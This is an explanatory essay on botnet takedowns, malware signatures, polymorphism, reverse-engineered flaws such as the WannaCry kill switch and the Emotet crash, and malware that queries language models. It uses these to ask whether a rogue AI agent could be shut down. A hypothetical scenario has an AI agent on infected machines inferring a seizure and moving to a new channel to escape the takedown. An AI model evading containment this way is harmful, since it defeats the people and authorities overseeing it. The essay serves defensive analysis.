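# Taking down fixed malware and taking down an adversary that adapts

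## What a takedown is, and what it means for malware to be fixed

Malware is software that criminals or spies run on other people's computers without permission, to steal data, send spam, lock files for ransom or attack further targets. A takedown is a coordinated action to cut off the people behind the malware from the servers, domains or accounts they use to run it. Police forces and security companies have carried out takedowns for well over a decade. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes a recent one in which police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains behind three malware kits.

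People often cite the record of malware takedowns as evidence on the newer question of whether anyone could shut down a rogue AI agent. Most malware is fixed code, meaning that its developers wrote its possible actions before release and it does not change until someone issues a new version. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses its own next steps towards a goal, and it can change its methods while it runs. But most malicious networks had people behind them who rewrote the code and replaced the servers after a setback, so takedowns have mostly been contests with adaptive humans who used fixed tools.

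### Malware, operators and command channels

A botnet is a group of infected computers, often thousands, that follow the same orders. Each computer is called a bot and earns a criminal little by itself. The operator is whoever runs the malware and its servers. The security literature usually calls the channel through which bots receive orders "command and control". *BotMiner*, by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, makes this channel part of its definition of a botnet, so infected computers without one are only separate infections.

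Operators send orders to their bots in one of two styles, which Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008), in *BotSniffer*, call push and pull. In the push style, every bot keeps a connection open to a server, often a chat server, and the operator's command reaches all of them at once. In the pull style, the operator leaves the command in a file on a web server, and the bots check that file at intervals, in one case every five seconds. A botnet may accept only a few types of command. One spam botnet that the paper describes accepted six, including sending spam, scanning for new victims and updating the program.

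Losing the channel would hurt the operator most. Lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara note that removing a single bot has little effect on the operator, whereas the command servers are open to attack. Knowing this, some operators have done away with the central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine holds a list of other infected machines and passes orders along. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality, a botnet of this design, ran for 23 years before police and security companies dismantled it in 2026.

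The person who operates malware may not have written it. Otto describes a market in which some people build and maintain the kits and rent or sell them to others, who carry out the break-ins. A takedown may therefore hurt a supplier, its customers or both.

### The stages of a takedown

Dittrich (2012), in *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*, places takedowns near the top of a scale of increasing force. At the lowest level, defenders only watch the traffic. At successively higher levels, they run captured malware in a closed test machine, log in to the command channel, and take control of that channel. A takedown, as Dittrich defines it, must block new infections, every connection to the command servers, and every way the operator could fight back. Eradication, which means removing the malware from every infected machine, ranks above a takedown. These levels are hard to separate in practice.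 A researcher who took part in a 2014 operation told Krebs on Security (2014) that it was a takeover rather than a takedown.

A takedown begins with detection. Antivirus programs and firewalls usually help only after someone has identified and classified a threat (Krebs on Security, 2010), so the first victims tend to be infected before anyone is warned. For the analysis that follows, a guide from SANS, a security training organisation, advises defenders to get a copy of the bot from an infected machine, and preferably several in case variants behave differently. They then reverse-engineer it, taking apart the compiled code to learn what it does, how it receives commands, and which systems would disrupt the botnet if they went offline.

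Mapping turns that knowledge into a list of targets: the servers, the domains, and the backup routes the bots use if the main one fails. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that mapping one botnet took nearly two years. Encrypted peer-to-peer networks are even harder to map from outside. Dittrich describes a botnet whose machines each contacted no more than a dozen or so others a day, so a week of watching revealed only a few hundred members. A botnet's size is also often uncertain. Kapko puts Sality at more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, while CrowdStrike, which did much of the technical work, reports in *Peer Pressure* (2026) just over 15,000 infected machines to which the operator could send malicious programs. The two figures count different things, and Dittrich found estimates for other botnets that differed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

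Seizing a server or redirecting a domain usually takes legal authority, often in several countries at once. *How to Dismantle a Botnet* (e Silva, 2014) lists restraining orders, injunctions and requests under mutual legal assistance treaties. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fed takedowns continue to frustrate cybercriminals* describes projects involving hundreds of warrants and months of judicial approval. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline, attributes much of the delay to evidence gathering and paperwork.

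Legal process seems to improve a takedown's chances, despite the delay. Dittrich tabulated nine well-publicised operations. Four of the five that used legal process succeeded at the first attempt, and none of the other four did. Nine cases chosen for their publicity prove little, and the operations with court orders may also have been better prepared. Still, the explanation Dittrich favours is plausible, that without legal compulsion the operator kept control of some servers and domains.

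The seizures then have to happen at the same time. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet with four separate command channels, one of which stored server addresses in a cryptocurrency's public transaction record, where no hosting company could delete them. If defenders close only three of the channels, the operator can use the fourth to send every bot a new address. In an earlier operation, according to CrowdStrike, defenders also had to disrupt the operator's back-end systems at the same moment to prevent a counter-move in the first few hours. Defenders commonly redirect the bots to a sinkhole, a server the defenders control that receives the connections meant for the operator.

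None of this removes the malware, and cleaning the machines can take far longer than the seizure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that computers infected with Sality still contact machines that CrowdStrike controls, which lets the company identify the infected computers. National computer emergency teams pass warnings to victims, as they did in an operation that Eurojust describes. Police could in principle order the bots to delete themselves, but courts have been wary. In a 2011 case that Dittrich recounts, a US court allowed the FBI to send the bots a "stop" command but required each computer owner's consent before it sent "remove".

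### What "predictable" means

Fixed malware is predictable in three easily confused ways, each of which helps the defender with a different part of a takedown.

One is that copies resemble each other, so what an analyst learns from one infected machine applies to the rest. The BotSniffer detector relies only on this resemblance and needs no prior sample of the malware. It groups the computers on a network by the outside server they contact. In each time window, it then checks whether a large share of a group, say half, reacts in the same way, for instance by starting to scan for new victims. Bots often react together because their programmers fixed the responses in advance, while people who happen to use the same chat server rarely do.

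The detector keeps a running score. Let θ₁ be the probability of seeing such a crowd in a given window if the group is a botnet, and θ₀ the probability if it is not. Each crowd adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) to the score, and each window without one adds ln((1−θ₁)/(1−θ₀)), which is negative. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln((1−β)/α), where α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed botnets that the user will accept. If, for example, θ₁ is 0.9, θ₀ is 0.1 and both error rates are 1%, each crowd adds about 2.2 and the threshold is about 4.6, so three crowds in a row trigger the alarm. The defender needs fewer observations when the bots are more alike.

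Malware samples can behave alike even when their files look different. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) tracked Dorkbot, a malware family whose operators replaced almost all of its files every week with files that had different digital fingerprints. Antivirus products detected it less often than the two other families in the study. The command channel is harder to vary. Gu and colleagues built BotSniffer on the observation that this channel seldom changes between bots or their variants.

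Malware can also be predictable over time. A program that an analyst studies in March will follow the same rules in June, unless someone has replaced it. This is true even of malware that computes a new list of contact addresses every day, because the rule that produces the list stays the same. This constancy makes slow preparation possible. In Dittrich's nine cases, between seven months and ten years passed from the first sighting of the malware to the takedown. Analysis that went out of date within a day would have been of little use in any of them.

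The remaining property is that the program cannot work out what a defender has done, such as seizing a server, and devise a new response. Fixed code does react to events, but only in ways its developers wrote before release. It may try a backup server if its main one goes silent, and some malware checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine. A defender who has read the code can know what these reactions are.

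### Three kinds of adversary

The effect of a takedown depends heavily on whether someone behind the malware can adapt it. Suppose a program called Lantern has infected 10,000 office computers. Every ten minutes each copy contacts a server for orders, and the code contains two backup addresses. At nine o'clock on a Monday the police seize the server and redirect both backup addresses to a sinkhole.

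Suppose first that Lantern is fixed code alone, because its author has lost interest or is in prison. Each copy will keep cycling through the server and its backups for as long as the computer works, so the police can take their time reading the list of victims from the sinkhole. But Lantern will also continue anything it does without orders. If it copies itself onto every memory stick, it will keep spreading. A real example is the worm that carried the WannaCry ransomware, which is still circulating according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a 2026 essay by the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017.

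Suppose Lantern now has a team of operators. The copies on the 10,000 computers behave exactly as before, but the operators can respond to the takedown. On Monday afternoon they find their control panel empty. They spend some days working out what the police knew, rent servers in another country and write a second version with more backup routes, perhaps under a new name. They have to infect computers again because they have lost the channel that would have carried the new version to the old machines. This is adaptation between versions. It takes the operators weeks of work, and they lose most of their botnet.

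In the last case, an AI agent is running on some of the infected machines. At ten past nine, its connection fails. The agent checks that other websites still load and infers that the address is lost. It then opens an account with an ordinary file-sharing service and uses it to reach the other machines. No analyst has seen this route, because it did not exist at nine o'clock. By the time the police look at their sinkhole, part of the network has moved. This is adaptation during an attack. If the agent relies on a model that a company hosts, the company can cut it off, but it can't cut off an agent that has its own copy of a model.

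### The people behind the code

Nearly all the botnets in the takedown record resemble Lantern, which has a team of operators. Dittrich quotes a commentator who says that when a takedown fails, such people "take a break and revise their code to be smarter, faster, and stealthier." Ife and colleagues tried to measure the reaction. They took download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week for a year, and followed three malware operations that police had acted against in late 2015. One grew throughout a 60-day sinkhole campaign. Another shrank sharply and moved to a different kind of server some months later. The third, Dorkbot, dipped briefly and then resumed its usual erratic pattern.

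The study acknowledges that it cannot establish that police action caused any of these changes. Dorkbot, for example, had begun to rotate its servers before the takedown. The study still calls some of the responses "predictable", in a looser sense borrowed from criminology, meaning that one can expect offenders to move elsewhere or retaliate without being able to name the next server.

Where botnet takedowns succeeded, they generally did so against opponents who could think and rebuild, which makes the successes more impressive than victories over a mindless program. But those opponents adapted slowly, so the successes are weaker evidence about AI agents than they first appear. An earlier study that Ife and colleagues summarise found that most takedowns had little remaining effect on spam after six weeks, and that those involving physical seizures lasted longest. Six weeks is a short time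 to gain from years of preparation, but it is much longer than the ten minutes in the Lantern example.

Some attackers already adapt during an attack. In the most damaging ransomware attacks, MalwareTech explains, automated tools often provide the first foothold, and a human intruder then works through the victim's network by hand, adjusting to whatever turns up. The essay cites CrowdStrike figures showing that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to higher access, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. But a human intruder can attend to only a few networks at once, and the malware left on each machine is still fixed. An AI agent could adapt as the intruder does on every machine it reaches. MalwareTech regards attacks automated by AI as extremely rare so far, though this is a judgement about what criminals have adopted, not about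 what the models can do.

The kinds of adversary therefore differ in how fast they adapt and in where they do it, which may be in an operator's office between versions or on the attacking system itself. As adaptation gets faster and moves onto the attacking system, which of the defenders' advantages disappear, which weaken, and which remain? A list of command servers is useful only while it is accurate. A court can still compel a hosting company after the attacker changes its plan, but it has to know which company to compel.

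## Recognising new copies of malware by signature

Copies of fixed malware resemble each other, so antivirus companies can recognise new copies by matching them against signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Of the advantages that fixed code gives defenders, this one looks the most vulnerable to a program that can rewrite itself. Virus writers had already found ways to weaken it by the early 1990s, long before language models.

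### From a captured sample to a signature

An antivirus company makes a signature from a captured sample of malware. A customer's antivirus program may upload a suspicious file, for example, or the company may leave poorly protected computers online as bait. An analyst or an automated system then looks for a feature that all copies of the malware probably share and harmless programs lack. The company tests this feature against a large collection of harmless files. If none of them match, the company sends the feature to customers' computers as a signature, and the antivirus program checks files for it as people download or open them.

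Testing signatures matters because a bad one can do more damage than the malware it is meant to detect. In April 2010, a faulty update from the antivirus company McAfee wrongly identified a core Windows XP file as a virus, and many office computers could no longer start properly.

The simplest kind of signature is a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's entire contents. Two different files practically never share a hash, so false alarms are very rare. But changing a single byte produces a different hash, so an attacker can defeat the signature by adding one meaningless character.

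A byte pattern is a sequence of bytes from inside the file, such as part of the routine that ransomware uses to lock documents. It still matches if the rest of the file changes. Short patterns match more altered copies, but they also match harmless files by chance. In files of a million random bytes each, a given four-byte sequence would appear in about one file in 4,300, causing about 230 false alarms in a million harmless files. An eight-byte sequence would cause practically none. Real programs are not random, and many contain the same borrowed code, so analysts have to test long patterns too. They often write patterns in YARA, a language that lets them combine several patterns and leave gaps for bytes that vary.

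A behaviour rule describes what a program does while it runs. One rule might raise an alarm when a program that arrived by email reads the memory where Windows keeps password data and then contacts an outside server. This rule would still work if every byte of the file changed, as long as the actions stayed the same, and an attacker can't easily drop those actions if they are the purpose of the attack. But harmless programs do many of the same things. Backup software, like ransomware, reads every document on a computer. Malware also has to start running before it shows any behaviour, so the alarm may come after some of the damage.

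### When variants change faster than signatures arrive

Suppose a new signature takes D hours to reach users, counted from the moment the attacker releases a variant, and the attacker replaces each variant after L hours. If attempted infections arrive at a steady rate, the signature protects users for this share of the variant's life:

(L − D) / L = 1 − D/L

If L is equal to D or shorter, the share is zero. With a delay of 12 hours, the results are:

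| Time each variant circulates (L) | Share of its life protected |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% |
| 24 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 0% |
| 1 hour | 0% |

In the last row, the signature arrives 11 hours after the attacker has abandoned the variant. Cutting the delay to six hours would raise the 24-hour figure to 75% but would not help against the hourly variants. The company would have to capture and analyse the variant, then test and distribute a signature, all within 30 minutes to protect users for even half of an hourly variant's life.

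This calculation assumes that every variant needs its own signature, as with hashes. A byte pattern or behaviour rule may match many variants in a row. If the malware changes every hour but one recognisable feature lasts a week, the relevant L is 168 hours and the protected share is 93%. Rapid rewriting helps the attacker only if it changes the feature that the signature matches.

### Malware that encrypts or rewrites itself

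Virus writers began working on this problem in the 1980s. The Cascade virus encrypted most of its own code with a key that varied between infected files, so the encrypted bytes varied too. But each copy needed a short unencrypted routine to decrypt the rest before it could run, and because this routine stayed the same, antivirus companies could use it as the signature. In 1990 a virus named 1260 varied the decryption routine as well, by reordering its instructions and inserting useless ones. Security researchers call such malware polymorphic. A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger soon released the Mutation Engine, a tool that let others make their viruses polymorphic without working out the method themselves.

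Defenders responded with emulation, running a suspicious program inside a simulated computer where it could do no harm. Once the program had decrypted itself, the scanner could search the simulated memory for the old byte pattern. Metamorphic viruses then removed the fixed pattern by rewriting their whole body at each infection, for instance by replacing one instruction with two others that had the same effect. This was hard to program. In Simile, a virus from 2002, the rewriting engine made up about nine-tenths of the code. The engine also travelled with the virus, so analysts could take it apart and learn what kinds of change it could make.

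Criminals later found it easier to alter the files on their own servers and send out fresh versions. Analysts then saw the altered files but never the engine that produced them. This was routine by 2015, as Dorkbot's weekly file changes show. Criminals can now buy polymorphism as a service, which MalwareTech argues is cheaper and more effective than building it with AI. For years, attackers have been able to send each victim a file with a unique hash without using a language model.

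Criminals can easily change ransomware's hash, but the ransomware must still lock files to be useful to them. Defenders have therefore moved towards detecting malware by its behaviour. Many organisations now run endpoint detection and response software, which records what programs do on each computer, including the files they open and the servers they contact.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

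Fred Cohen, who wrote one of the first academic papers on computer viruses in 1984, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a "possibly evolved" copy of itself, so this already covered viruses that change.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect detector exists and a virus writer has a copy. The virus writer can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program does nothing, so the label is wrong. If the detector labels it harmless, the program infects other files, so the label is wrong again. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether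 it will eventually stop.

Detection remained useful because the proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. It doesn't show how often a real product will be wrong about the malware that criminals write. A product can also accept some false alarms, for example by flagging any program it cannot classify. Software that watches programs as they run can stop Cohen's contrary program when it tries to alter another file, without having to predict what the program will do, but it still has to distinguish an infection from a legitimate software update.

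David Chess and Steve White of IBM extended the result in 2000. They showed that some viruses can take so many forms that no detector can recognise them all without also flagging harmless programs, even if the detector's designer knows the virus. Their result also concerns perfect detection. Both limits already applied when signatures were catching large amounts of ordinary malware, so neither explains why AI would make the defender's position worse.

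### Malware that requests code from a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware its analysts had found that queried a language model while running. The best-known example is PROMPTFLUX, a script that poses as an installer and requests new code from Google's Gemini model to avoid recognition by antivirus programs. In one version, the developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, although the script still logged the model's answers. Another version contained a prompt to rewrite the whole program every hour, which would put that version in the bottom row of the table above.

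PROMPTFLUX was an experiment, however, and Google's analysts judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. The hourly prompt also required every new version to keep the decoy installer, the instructions for the next rewrite and the same API key, a secret code that identifies a customer to the AI service. A defender could have searched for these features, though a capable model might have disguised them differently each time.

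Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for February 2026 describes HONESTCUE, malware that asks Gemini for the source code for the second stage of an attack. HONESTCUE compiles that code and runs it in memory, so the new program never appears as a file on the disk. It does not change its own code. The analysts thought a single person or small group was probably still testing the idea. They had seen no AI technique in malware that amounted to a "revolutionary" change in the threat.

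Two other widely reported programs also appear to have been experiments. PromptLock, which the press described as the first AI-powered ransomware, came from researchers at New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. MalTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware on request, but The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it.

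A more ambitious design appeared in September 2026. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows program that puts each decision to as many as four commercial language models and carries out the action that gets the most votes. Once installed, it needs no orders from a human operator. Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, linked its developer to posts on criminal forums but could not confirm any attack. The public copy contained placeholder API keys, so the team never saw the system run from start to finish. The models choose from a short menu that the developer wrote in advance, which gives them far less freedom than an AI agent such as the one that drove an experimental worm. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that one option on the menu, "move", had no code behind it.

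Some malware used in real attacks calls on language models. The clearest case is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025. While displaying a fake image generator, it sent fixed prompts to an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, a company that runs AI models for others. The model returned Windows commands for collecting documents, and the malware ran them without checks. Another example, QUIETVAULT, stole software developers' passwords and access tokens, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

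Attackers have also put AI-written code into malware before releasing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 describes two families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless decoy code to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, and CANFAIL included comments, probably written by the AI model, that labelled the decoy code as unused. Both families worked in real attacks, but neither rewrote itself while running.

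Some vendors' claims go well beyond this record. According to slides from a Cisco keynote, malware that rewrites itself using AI made up 22% of "advanced persistent threats" in 2025. That term normally refers to skilled groups of attackers, so it is unclear what the 22% is a share of, and the slides credit some other figures to a website that collects statistics. In a November 2025 report, Google's analysts listed five malware families with new AI capabilities. Only PROMPTFLUX rewrote its own source code, and the analysts classed it as experimental. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, which reviewed public cases up to late 2025, concluded that many announcements of the "first" AI malware concerned narrow demonstrations.

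### What the new code still has to do

Code that a model writes during an attack can evade a hash or byte pattern taken from an earlier attack. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* accepts this but notes that the program requesting the code contains recognisable prompts and API keys. SentinelOne's researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that contained such keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is a poor signature. The researchers also searched for prompts and used a language model to judge whether they were malicious, which led them to MalTerminal.

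The new code also has to perform many of the old actions. One of PROMPTSTEAL's prompts requested commands to copy office documents into a named folder. The model could write the commands differently each time, but the documents would still end up in the same folder. HONESTCUE's prompts were even more specific, naming the Windows functions that the new code should use to download and run a file. However the code is written, it must make system calls to carry out these steps, and security software can watch those calls.

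Stealing passwords is also hard to disguise. Windows keeps a scrambled form of some users' passwords in the memory of a process called LSASS, and an intruder who copies it can often log in to other machines. MalwareTech explains that security products are good at detecting the known ways of doing this, and that the resulting alerts almost always indicate a real attack. These attacks still succeed, often because the organisation takes too long to act on the alert. Faster attackers would do more damage during that delay, even if every detection rule kept working.

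Most of these programs also need to connect to a model, which gives defenders a way to detect them. Defenders can't just block the commercial services that the Talos program contacts, because thousands of legitimate applications use them. The Talos researchers whom Decipher quotes recommend looking for combinations of behaviour instead, such as contacting several AI services and also reading the memory of LSASS, which few legitimate programs do. CraftedSignal's *Suspicious Processes Connecting to Large Language Model Endpoints* gives a simpler rule that flags connections to AI services from common Windows scripting tools or from programs without a publisher's digital signature. Rules like this will probably raise more false alarms as ordinary software comes to rely on AI. Akamai also describes malware that disguised its communications as requests to an AI service, though it left out fields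 that a real request would contain.

An AI company can also revoke a key, which would stop a program like PROMPTFLUX from obtaining new code. Revoking keys works less well against the other designs. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, which an attacker can replace, and QUIETVAULT relied on the victim's own AI tools. The operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android program in Google's May 2026 report, could send it a new Gemini key through their command channel. PromptLock avoided commercial services. SonicWall reports that it used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run.

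If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own server, the malware depends on a server that police may be able to find and seize. If the model runs on the victim's computer, the attacker has to install a file of more than ten gigabytes and use a lot of computing power, both of which a defender might notice. As of late 2025, Recorded Future had found no confirmed case of malware that carried its own model. Smaller models have kept improving, so file size and computing power may not remain obstacles.

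Behaviour rules also have a weakness, because someone has to write them in advance. An attacker who can test malware against a security product can look for a sequence of actions that triggers no alarm, and a language model makes that search easier. A system that could also change its actions during an attack might find another route after security software blocked the first. CyberInsider, summarising Google's findings from the third quarter of 2026, describes an operation in which AI agents fixed errors and changed their internet addresses without continuous human direction. The agents used established hacking techniques, which existing behaviour rules may already cover, but the attacker built the system and launched a large credential-theft campaign in less than six hours.

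## Finding weaknesses by reverse engineering the code

A behaviour rule protects only the computers whose security software applies it. Analysts usually have to reverse-engineer malware to disable it on other people's machines or to break into the servers behind it. They use a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, or a decompiler, which reconstructs something closer to the original source code.

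StealC, a password-stealing program that criminals rented by the month, shows what analysts can learn about malware from its code. Police and companies seized its servers in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026), the program quits on computers set to Russian, Ukrainian or any of three other languages. It does nothing harmful after an expiry date written into the file, and it exits at once if it cannot register with its command server. The file also contains the key that encrypts its messages to the server, so anyone who extracts the key can read them.

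Customers' copies of StealC had different settings, such as the server address, but copies of the same version worked the same way. Once analysts had found where the program kept its settings and how it encrypted them, they could extract them automatically. *StealC You Later* (Proofpoint, 2026) describes how researchers at Proofpoint and IBM used scripts to extract the server address and keys from every sample they could find. They then wrote a program that imitated an infected computer. The criminals' servers sent it the addresses of further malware, which helped the researchers work out which customers were connected.

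### The WannaCry kill switch

The best-known case of a flaw in fixed code helping defenders came on 12 May 2017, when WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it carried ransomware. It entered through a flaw in Windows file sharing and put the same file on every new victim's computer. Mackenzie explains in *WannaCry Aftershock* that this file first tried to connect to a web domain with a long, random-looking name. The program exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise began spreading and locking files.

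Nobody owned the domain that morning, so every connection failed. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), MalwareTech recalls getting a sample that afternoon, seeing it contact an unregistered domain and registering the domain straight away. This was routine for MalwareTech, who had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, mainly to count infected machines and warn their owners.

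For several hours, it was unclear what registering the domain had done. A colleague who read the code at first concluded that it had set off the encryption. MalwareTech then ran the sample twice on a test machine. Nothing happened when the domain was reachable, but the program locked the test files when the connection was blocked. Because every copy contained the same instructions, those two runs showed how all of them would behave.

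MalwareTech thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test machines answer every web request, even for domains that do not exist, so a reply from an unregistered domain suggests that an analyst is watching. Another theory is that the worm's creators wanted a way to stop it if it got out of control. *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (Grooten, 2017) finds neither theory satisfactory, since researchers commonly register such domains and someone was bound to register this one.

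If the check was meant to detect test machines, registering the domain made every computer that could reach it look like one. A person might have wondered why computers all over the world were suddenly giving the same answer, but WannaCry had no instruction to check the result or try a second made-up domain. The Necurs trojan used a stricter test. According to MalwareTech, it contacted five random domains and quit only if all five returned the same address. But Necurs' developers had also written that test in advance.

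A copy that had passed the check before the registration could keep locking files and sending itself to other computers, but each new copy ran the check and exited. No copy could remove the check, because the file could not rewrite itself.

The protection had gaps because WannaCry could not connect through a proxy, an intermediary server that many offices use for web traffic, so its check for the domain could still fail on those networks. Microsoft also had to tell administrators not to block the domain, as they normally would for an address that malware contacts. The protection lasts only while someone keeps the domain online. Mackenzie reports that one of the two researchers who registered it said the check prevented about 60 million ransomware launches in June 2019 alone.

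The check was easy to remove, as MalwareTech warned the next day. A version with no working check appeared on VirusTotal on 14 May. By 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) had reported a sample with a different domain, which the company registered. Mackenzie's team at the security company Sophos later examined 2,725 variants from late 2018, and all of them bypassed the check. In some, the domain differed from the original by only two letters. Someone had apparently edited the finished files directly, which suggests that the original authors did not make the changes.

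Those variants did little harm because the archive containing the ransomware was damaged in all 2,725, so they spread without locking anything. They even gave some protection, since the original WannaCry skips computers that already have a copy. The defenders were lucky. The kill switch had disabled the original file for years, but other people needed only two days to produce a version without the switch.

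### The bug that crashed Emotet

Analysts also look for flaws on purpose. Emotet was a botnet that spread by email and installed other criminals' malware. In February 2020 its developers changed how it installed itself. The new version looked in the Windows registry, a database of settings, for a value that held its own file name. In *EmoCrash*, Quinn (2020) describes finding that Emotet did not check the length of this value, so a value that was too long overflowed the memory set aside for it and crashed the program.

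Within about 48 hours of Emotet's update, Quinn had written a script that put 832 bytes of data where they would make Emotet crash. On a clean computer, Emotet crashed before it could install itself. On an infected one, it crashed when it next started, leaving entries in the Windows log that helped staff find it. Quinn's employer, the security company Binary Defense, checked that the script would not harm victims' computers, then shared it through private networks of defenders, who agreed not to post it publicly.

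The script worked for 182 days. It kept working after an April update replaced the installation method, because Emotet still read the old registry value when looking for earlier installations to remove. Emotet's developers deleted the faulty code on 6 August. A Binary Defense director said in Decipher's *EmoCrash exploit helped slow the spread of Emotet for months* that they probably did so during ordinary development, without knowing about the script.

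The 182 days make the benefit look larger than it was. Emotet stopped sending spam on 7 February, before Binary Defense had begun distributing the script, and started again on 17 July. The script was therefore in use during Emotet's full email campaign for only about three weeks. While the spam was paused, the script helped organisations find existing infections. Quinn doesn't estimate how many infections it prevented overall.

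### Publishing a flaw or keeping it secret

Keeping a flaw secret limits how many victims can benefit from it, and security companies disagree about when secrecy is justified. Their most public dispute concerned DarkSide, a ransomware gang. Ransomware usually locks files with a public key and unlocks them with a matching private key, which the gang sells to the victim. DarkSide had generated a new pair of keys for each victim. In late 2020 it began supplying its ransomware to affiliates, criminals who carried out the attacks for a share of the ransom, and after that some victims were given the same pair. A private key bought by one victim could then unlock the files of others who shared that pair.

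Ransomware researchers Fabian Wosar, of the security company Emsisoft, and Michael Gillespie noticed this in December 2020 while examining a tool that a victim had bought from the gang. They and their colleagues began discreetly looking for other victims. On 11 January 2021, Bitdefender's *Darkside Ransomware Decryption Tool* (2021) offered everyone a free decryptor, a tool that restores locked files without payment. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) reports that DarkSide said the next day it had fixed the problem and thanked Bitdefender for its help. The gang said the problem had affected up to 40% of its keys.

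Wosar told ProPublica that the leading gangs now employ people who can take a decryptor apart, find the flaw it relies on and fix it within 24 hours. Bitdefender replied that most victims have no contact with specialists and will never hear of a tool shared quietly. It added that criminals can discover a secret tool by posing as victims. The company had helped more than a dozen DarkSide victims directly and believed many others had used the tool on their own.

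A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that B existing victims still have locked files and that the gang attacks n more each week. A secret effort reaches a share s of victims and lasts T weeks before the gang fixes the flaw. Publication reaches a larger share p, but the gang fixes the flaw almost at once, so only existing victims benefit. Secrecy then helps s(B + nT) victims and publication helps pB. Secrecy helps more people if:

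T > B(p − s) / (sn)

If there are 40 existing victims and five new ones a week, and secrecy reaches a quarter of them while publication reaches three-quarters, the flaw has to stay secret for more than 16 weeks for secrecy to help more victims than publication. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bitdefender's argument is strongest when many victims are already waiting and few of them know whom to ask. Defenders can also publish the tool after the gang has fixed the flaw, which favours secrecy, although some victims will have paid by then.

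ProPublica suggests that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that DarkSide attacked in May 2021, might have recovered quietly instead of paying $4.4 million if Bitdefender had said nothing. But the flaw would have had to remain unfixed for about four more months, and Wosar and Gillespie accept that the gang might have found it sooner. An earlier case better supports their argument for keeping quiet. In 2014, Wosar quietly used a flaw in ransomware called CryptoDefense to help clean at least 350 infected computers. Symantec then published details of the flaw, and the criminals released a corrected version within 24 hours.

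Emsisoft got another chance after DarkSide's members returned as BlackMatter. *Hitting the BlackMatter gang where it hurts* describes a new mistake in the gang's code, which Emsisoft used secretly, with help from police and national emergency teams, until the gang fixed it. By its own account, the company saved victims from tens of millions of dollars in demands. It also knew of flaws in about a dozen other active ransomware families but would not name them. But after outsiders used a leaked ransom note to join and mock one negotiation, the gang restricted access to its chat site, and Emsisoft lost one of its best ways of finding victims.

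The StealC flaw was in the criminals' server software. The control panel that each customer installed saved stolen files under the names that infected computers sent. It did not remove slashes from those names, so someone posing as an infected computer could place a file outside the intended folder. The intruder could then control the server by placing a small program there. Researchers at Proofpoint and IBM found the flaw in early 2026 while working with police. StealC's developers patched it in February, but police still used it to search and seize servers in the operation that ended in June.

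Proofpoint does not explain how the flaw remained useful after the patch. Police may have entered some servers before February, or some customers may never have installed the update, since each ran a separate copy of the panel. Either way, the developers' patch did not immediately protect every customer. Another criminal had probably found the same flaw and used it to steal from fellow customers.

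In January 2026 the security company CyberArk published a different flaw in the StealC panel. Techzine reports that CyberArk's researchers had used the flaw to learn about one customer, including the type of computer and, after a lapse in July 2025, an internet address in Ukraine. Publishing the flaw may have damaged StealC more than keeping it secret would have. SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn't* (2026) shows that new infections fell by more than 90% between January and the takedown, most steeply around when the flaw was disclosed and patched. SpyCloud argues that customers left because they no longer trusted the panel.

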